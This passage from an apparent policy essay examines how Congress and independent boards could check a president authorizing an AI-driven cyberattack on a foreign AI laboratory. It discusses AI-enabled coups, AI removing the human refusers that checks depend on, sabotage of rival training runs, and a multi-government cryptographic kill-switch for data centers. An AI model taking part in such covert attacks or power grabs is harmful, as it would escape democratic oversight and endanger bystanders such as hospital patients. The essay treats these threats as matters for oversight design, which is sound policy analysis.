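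The permission must also cover decisions that no person will have time to make. Bostrom expects the judgment and values of people in key positions to matter more the faster AI develops. During an attack that takes minutes, the software would have to make some of those judgments. The president should therefore decide beforehand what the system must do if, for example, it finds hospital records on the same disks as the foreign model.

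### Review that comes too late

An inspector might discover a year later that the laboratory had been far from building a dangerous system. By then nobody could restore the research or bring back patients who had died because doctors lost their records.

An attack like this could also weaken the people meant to review it. Bostrom warns that AGI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. A president whose chosen company controls the only advanced system might have much less to fear from a congressional hearing than Reagan did.

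Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence partly because of long-standing checks, including generals who refuse illegal orders. But he thinks a chief executive who tried to seize power might not need employees to cooperate, because AI would be doing most of their work. The same could be true of a president and her generals. The Manhattan Project needed so many workers that rumors reached members of Congress. If AI let six people do similar work, far fewer people would know about it or have a chance to refuse.

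### Emergencies and the danger of tipping off rivals

If the laboratory might lose control of its system on Thursday, a president who waited until Monday to consult Congress would be failing at her job. A good statute should allow for such emergencies. But an emergency justifies only what can't wait. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of possible responses, from spying and covert interference with a rival's training runs to open attacks on data centers. In the invented case, the president might be able to slow the laboratory down for two weeks and use that time to ask Congress about destroying its work. The risk is that the laboratory might notice and move its research somewhere safer.

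The emergency also can't explain why there were no rules in advance. The company would have needed time to develop a system capable of such an attack, and officials who knew about the project could have asked Congress for a statute during that time.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that any publicity would tip off the laboratory, which could then disconnect its computers. That is a good reason to hide the target and the date, as the public statute allows, but a much weaker reason to hide the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage deters rivals only if each side's willingness to carry it out is common knowledge. On their view, a secret rule would lose most of its deterrent value.

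They also think that large AI projects are easy to spy on and that rumors alone can make rivals fear the worst. Voters could therefore know nothing about a secret project while a foreign government learns enough to be alarmed. This applies less to the attack itself, which doesn't require a new data center and might surprise everyone. Publishing the rule is also risky, because other countries might respond by authorizing attacks on American laboratories.

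### Testing the remedies

Independent technical advice would help the president understand what she was approving. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but the proposed board could forbid a step it considered unsafe. It would need a supermajority to approve decisions that might be irreversible, and the developers would have to show that their system was safe before going ahead.

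In the invented case, such a board could test the company's system on a copy of a hospital network and then tell the president whether to believe the company's promise. But Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, so it wouldn't decide whether the United States should attack the laboratory. This limit is sensible because voters haven't chosen the experts to make foreign policy. It also means the board's approval can't replace the public's consent. Qualified members may also be hard to find. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

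An expiry date on the president's permission would stop the company from acting in December on what she believed in March. If the permission lapsed after ten days, someone would have to check whether the laboratory was still working on the dangerous system before she renewed the permission. Bush's renewals of Stellarwind show that such checks can become routine when everyone involved works for the president, so each renewal should require a new report from the independent board. The company should also have to give up its access to the foreign network when the permission lapses. But an expiry date would not help once the company had destroyed the research.

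A vote in closed session would let legislators refuse beforehand, which the Gang of Eight can't do. The Constitution lets each house keep parts of its journal secret, and both houses can meet behind closed doors. A vote by the intelligence committees would be quicker and less likely to leak, but a committee veto would probably be struck down under *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress can't overturn an executive decision by itself. Congress could instead prohibit irreversible attacks of this kind unless both houses pass a short law approving one, with the target named in a secret annex.

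This would mean trusting all 535 members of Congress with the secret, at least for a few hours, and a leak could ruin the attack. That risk is too great for most covert actions, but it seems reasonable for an act that could permanently change the balance of power, especially if the members see the board's report before they vote. Without the report, they would be relying on the same company as the president.

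A fixed disclosure date, say eighteen months after the attack, would let voters judge the decision while the people who made it might still be in office. Officials who expect publication may also be more careful. But officials can miss the date, as the administration did with the surveillance court's ruling on Section 702. Congress could make delay less tempting by requiring officials to give the records to its auditor before the attack. It could also withhold the company's payment and protection from lawsuits until the government published the records, giving the company a strong reason to press for disclosure.

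These remedies would mostly protect Americans. The patients whose records were at risk would still have no say. Bostrom suggests giving other countries some control over an AI company through an arrangement in which several governments each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centers keep running only while enough of those governments send regular signals. He proposes this mainly to protect foreign investors if the American government tries to seize the company. The arrangement could also let those governments stop the company from using its system in ways they opposed, but only if they knew what the company was about to do.
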